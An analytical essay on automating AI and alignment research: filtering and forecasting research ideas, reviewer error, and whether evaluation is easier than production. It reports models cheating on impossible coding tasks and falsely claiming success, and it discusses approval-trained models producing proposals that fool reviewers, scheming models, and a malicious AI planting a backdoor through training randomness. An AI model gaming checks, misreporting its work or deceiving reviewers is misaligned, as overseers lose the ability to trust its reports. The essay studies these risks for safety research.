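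Training a model to propose better ideas can raise their average quality without improving the best ones. When the researchers rewarded a model for the measured performance of its ideas, average accuracy in the mathematics task rose from 25% to 34%, counting failed runs as zero, but the best result in each batch didn't improve. In the language model task, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 by the end. If the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, this kind of training could keep raising the average while making exceptional ideas less likely.

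In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), one agent improved a model's accuracy by 26.9 percentage points, and its first successful change contributed most of that gain. The later gains were small, and one of them was 1% of the total. But the first change added a feedforward layer, a standard component that the starting model lacked. The first change to fix an obvious gap brings a large gain, so the unequal gains may reflect the starting model more than the ideas.

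### Can a model forecast the result?

Some systems filter ideas with a small experiment. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that tests each idea on part of a benchmark, drops those that do much worse than the baseline, revises the borderline ones and runs only the successful ones on the whole benchmark. The dropped ideas never get a full test, so nobody learns how many would have succeeded.

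Forecasting a result takes even less compute than running a small experiment. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and run 288 changes to machine learning programs. Five models then predicted the score after each change, given the existing program and the new code. Most changes had little effect. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance (a correlation of 0.70) and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. The weakest, Kimi K3, had a correlation of 0.36.

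A correlation of 0.70 is far higher than peer reviewers achieve, but the task was easier. Half of the proposals were deliberate attempts to make the program worse, and telling these from attempted improvements is easier than ranking ideas that are all meant to help. The forecasters also saw finished code, and the three strongest did worse when they had only a description of the idea. Accuracy also varied by task, with Opus 5.5's forecasts explaining 94% of the variance in one and 39% in another.

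Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because the models typically forecast 1.2 standard deviations or less when the actual change was two. I don't think this is a fault, because any forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes do. A laboratory choosing ideas has more use for the average actual change at a given forecast. From the study's figures, when the forecast was 1, the actual change averaged about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3. The forecasts were therefore slightly too extreme, and a laboratory should scale them down before deciding whether to run an experiment.

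The study also measured how much execution matters by having two models each implement the same 66 ideas. In 58 cases, the results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, by contrast, 84% of one model's ideas for the mathematics task ran successfully when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when another model wrote it. For small, precise changes to a program, the result seems to depend heavily on whether the code runs, but not much on which model wrote it. I assumed earlier that execution and luck account for half of the variance. That is probably too high for such ideas, though not for projects that take a person months.

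## Alignment research whose success cannot be measured directly

Benchmarks can show whether a training method makes today's models less deceptive or harder to trick, but not whether it would work on a far more capable model, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out. There is no benchmark for other alignment research, such as deciding which risks matter most or judging whether the evidence shows that a model is safe. No study has followed such proposals to a measured outcome, so we don't know how unequal their value is or how well any score predicts it. We have to rely on arguments, some of which conflict.

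### Is the value of alignment ideas heavy-tailed?

The value of research ideas may be heavy-tailed because an idea's value is roughly its importance times its tractability (how much progress competent people could make) times its novelty. Suppose these three factors are independent and lognormal, and an increase of one standard deviation in the log of any factor triples that factor. Then the standard deviation of log value (σ) is 1.9, and the top 1% of ideas account for 34% of the total value. If the same increase only doubles the factor, σ is 1.2 and the top 1% account for 13%.

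Importance and tractability are probably not independent, because someone has usually already worked on a problem that is both important and easy. If their logarithms have a correlation of −0.5, the 34% falls to 22%. We can't tell from the ratings in TASTE which figure is closer to the truth, because on a scale from 1 to 5 no proposal can score more than five times as high as another.

The case against starts by distinguishing problems where the outcome depends on the best contribution from those where it depends on the worst. A search for a vaccine succeeds if one candidate works, however many fail, but one faulty seal can destroy a rocket whose other parts are excellent. Science is mostly the first kind of problem, because wrong theories tend to drop out of use eventually.

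AI safety may depend more on the worst contributions than on the best. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single insight will make AI safe, and that developers will need several layers of protection (defence in depth). Even a brilliant idea is worth little until people adopt it, and adoption is slow. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that files are genuine, but many systems still used it in 2020.

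Layers of protection also limit how much one technique can be worth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one of every ten billion cases, and each technique divides the remaining risk by 10. A technique that failed only 1% of the time would divide the risk by 100, as much as two of the original techniques combined. To match a hundred of them, a technique would have to fail only once in 10¹⁰⁰ cases, so by this measure protective techniques can't be very unequal in value.

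But the failures are probably not independent. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Suppose each of the ten techniques still fails 10% of the time, but in 1% of cases a common cause makes them all fail. The overall risk is then 1%. An eleventh technique with the same weakness leaves the risk at 1%, however good it is otherwise, while one that fails half the time for unrelated reasons cuts it to 0.5%.

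The few ideas that fail for different reasons than existing approaches could therefore still be worth far more than the rest. A filter that scores each proposal on its own will miss them, because their value depends on what other researchers are already doing.

The value of ideas seems likely to be heavy-tailed in research that looks for new techniques or new ways to detect misbehaviour, since people can drop the attempts that fail. A heavy tail is a poor description of judging whether a model is safe to release, because one serious mistake there can outweigh many good contributions.

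Some alignment researchers argue for pursuing many imperfect approaches, even though none looks sufficient. Big scientific problems have seldom been solved by one clearly correct idea. Copernicus's sun-centred model did not at first predict planetary positions as well as the old earth-centred one. Partly wrong ideas can still lead to new evidence, and different approaches lead to different evidence. On this view, proposals should not be judged by whether they would solve alignment, because almost every useful proposal would fail that test.

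The history of unpromising ideas that turned out well is less encouraging than it looks, because we forget the many that didn't. A chance discovery may also be useful for something other than alignment, and alignment researchers have a particular problem to solve and perhaps not much time. The argument from history is a good reason to keep a shortlist varied, but it doesn't help anyone tell which mistakes will be productive.

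### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Mistakes are productive only if someone notices them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may fail to notice serious mistakes in automated alignment research, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but are systematically wrong on others. Bowkis and colleagues put three parts of alignment research in this last group: deciding what an experiment implies about a more advanced model, combining many findings into one estimate of risk, and choosing which research directions to pursue. Filtering proposals is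 part of choosing directions, so they would expect people to do it badly.

Current models already make many errors in research. In examples from a paper by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. Errors like these are fairly easy to catch. The researchers worry more about mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

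They also argue that training a model on human approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to look. This doesn't by itself make the research worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers have an obvious error and 20 others have a subtle one. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 28 flawed papers get through. If training removes 90 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, 19 get through, even though the share of flawed papers that reviewers catch falls from 77% to 37%.

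The outcome is worse if training also makes some errors harder to see. If 30 of those 90 obvious errors become subtle, the number of flawed papers still halves, from 120 to 60, but 46 of them now get through. The argument therefore depends on whether training for approval creates subtle errors or only fails to remove existing ones, and nobody has measured this for alignment research.

Errors that many papers share do damage even when reviewers judge each paper correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing a hidden goal. To put numbers on this, suppose the model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if it isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. If all ten results are reassuring and the papers are independent, the chance that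 the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would have passed as easily as an honest one. The chance that the model is scheming is then 1 in 11. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would leave it at 1 in 11. A single study that cut the chance of the assumption being false to 1% would lower it to about 1 in 100. AI-written papers are especially likely to share a false assumption, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots.

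In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments and a better theory made it untenable. Alignment researchers may not find their mistakes in time, because a false assurance of safety could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Someone training an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, and then run a company. Each step is riskier but more informative, and even a failure at the last step might be survivable. Alignment may have no such intermediate steps. Griffin says that whether it does depends partly on how smoothly AI improves, and a reader replies that progress so far has been rapid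 but continuous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, evidence from one is more likely to apply to the next, though small errors could still build up.

### Ideas that do harm

In the earlier calculations, the worst proposal was a worthless one, which wastes one test. Some research does much more damage. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent study linking vaccination to autism did more harm than thousands of forgotten papers. In alignment, the equivalent would be a flawed method or safety test that developers trust.

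The argument of Bowkis and colleagues also undermines the assumption that errors are independent of value. If a model has learned to write what reviewers approve of, misleading proposals will collect at the top of the ranking. In the table, which extends the earlier example with σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.6, one proposal in 1,000 has a flaw that ranks it above all the others. Suppose that acting on a flawed proposal does 100 times as much harm as the average proposal does good, and that a flawed proposal caught by a later check is worth nothing. The figures give the average value of the selected proposals as a multiple of the pool's average.

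| Selection rate | Later checks catch 90% of flawed proposals | Later checks catch none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 6.1 | −2.9 |
| 0.2% | 2.1 | −43 |

With no later checks, the average is highest at a selection rate of about 7%, and selecting 1% is worse than selecting nothing. If later checks catch 90% of flawed proposals, the best rate is just under 1%. Filtering hard before testing is therefore safe only if people can find the flaws afterwards.

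The checks have to be different from the filter. If the same model, or reviewers with the same blind spot, choose the proposals and judge the results, the right-hand column is closer to the truth. The harm of 100 is an assumption, and most alignment proposals could never do nearly that much damage. A study of how models represent numbers might waste three months, but a method for certifying that a model is safe to release could do serious harm if it is wrong.

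### Is evaluating research easier than producing it?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating research is easier than producing it. If that is true, AI systems can write most of the research while people judge it. Evaluation is easier in many other areas too. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they could never build.

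For research, Leike cites the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. A paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the two committees agreed on 77% of decisions. Random decisions would have produced 65% agreement, which makes that result less impressive. Leike also cites 94% agreement about which papers to choose for talks or spotlights. This figure seems to count the 831 papers that neither committee chose, and random choices would also have produced 94% agreement. Only three papers were chosen by both committees.

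The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that reviewers can learn something about a paper in about 1% of the time it took to produce. This makes evaluation fast, but filtering also requires accuracy, and peer reviewers' scores correlate with later citations at only about 0.2 to 0.3.

Leike acknowledges exceptions, such as nutritional supplements. Buyers can't easily tell what a pill contains or whether it works, so poor products flood the market. Work designed to mislead can also be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Leike also leaves open how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it when there is no real-world feedback, such as when a reviewer can't safely run code. Alignment research can involve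 both misleading work and a lack of real-world feedback.

Leike also argues that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, human researchers would be stuck too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others. This is a fair objection to holding AI-written research to an impossible standard. But people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague, and the same text can deserve less trust when a model wrote it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a human researcher is honestly trying to get the right answer, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI system.

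A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post by Leike, objects that rewarding whatever looks promising to a reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. How much this matters depends on whether a laboratory only selects proposals or also trains the model on the reviewers' choices. A filter that selects 1% of proposals can raise the share of misleading ones at most a hundredfold, because it can't pass more of them than the pool contains. If one proposal in 100,000 would fool the reviewers, at most one in 1,000 selected proposals would. Training has no such limit, because it can change how often the model writes misleading proposals.

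### Using measurable research to help with the rest

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, they only need to see whether a number improved. In what the essay calls normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but new data or mathematics can show that they are wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

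Much alignment research belongs to the first two kinds. The automated researchers described earlier reduced ten known failures because benchmarks could score their attempts. Leike, by then at Anthropic, lists other measurable areas in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), including whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels and how well safeguards withstand automated attacks. But Leike also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although they were the main focus of the team's supervision research for much of 2025.

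Carlsmith proposes automating the measurable research first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed them could find them with an AI system's help. They could also test whether physicists from other fields can use a model to reproduce recent string theory results that the model hasn't seen.

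Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that solving these problems has commercial value, since companies need to evaluate AI-written work in biology and business too. A commenter on the essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, replies that companies can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement and may allow no second attempt. Commercial research may therefore produce methods that work well where mistakes eventually reduce sales, but not address the hardest part of alignment.

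Measurable and unmeasurable tasks are also hard to separate. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* points out that an agent writing ordinary research code makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Checking only the tasks that look hard to measure would miss these. A benchmark score is evidence about a future model only if someone correctly judges that the benchmark is relevant, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust that judgement too.

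Leike suggests compensating for weak research taste by letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and repeating the most interesting results many times. Repetition rules out lucky results but doesn't catch a flaw shared by every run, such as a badly tuned baseline. When a result affects whether a model is safe to release, testing it with a different method or another company's model would be a better check than rerunning the same experiment.

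Despite their disagreement, the two sides recommend similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also want to test AI systems on completed research that the models haven't seen, and to find out whether AI help lets non-experts reach the same conclusions as experts. These tests could provide the first estimates of ρ for fuzzy research, but they would cover only settled questions, which are probably easier to judge than open ones.

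### What a proof checker changes

A laboratory can filter ideas much harder when checking is almost free of error, as it can be in mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a computer checks every step, however long the proof is. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than eleven days to read a million-line proof, and could still miss a mistake.

With such a checker, it makes sense to generate enormous numbers of attempts. Suppose one attempt in a million contains a correct proof. A reviewer who wrongly accepted 1% of the failed attempts would pass about 10,000 false proofs for every correct one. A proof checker would pass the correct one and practically nothing else. Training a model against the checker doesn't make it less accurate, provided the software has no exploitable bug, because it rejects false steps however persuasive they are. Without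 a checker, mathematics has the same problem as other fields, and Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs by language models.

Even in mathematics, where a proof checker can test correctness almost perfectly, people still have to judge which theorems are worth proving. But an unimportant theorem that passes the checker does little harm.

Alignment researchers can use proof checkers for the mathematical parts of their work, but stating what to prove is difficult. Mathematicians usually agree on exactly what a conjecture says before anyone tries to prove it, but nobody has a formal definition of a safe AI system that covers everything people care about. Dung and Mai warn that a system could satisfy a mathematical guarantee of safety and still cause a catastrophe because the guarantee defined safety too narrowly.
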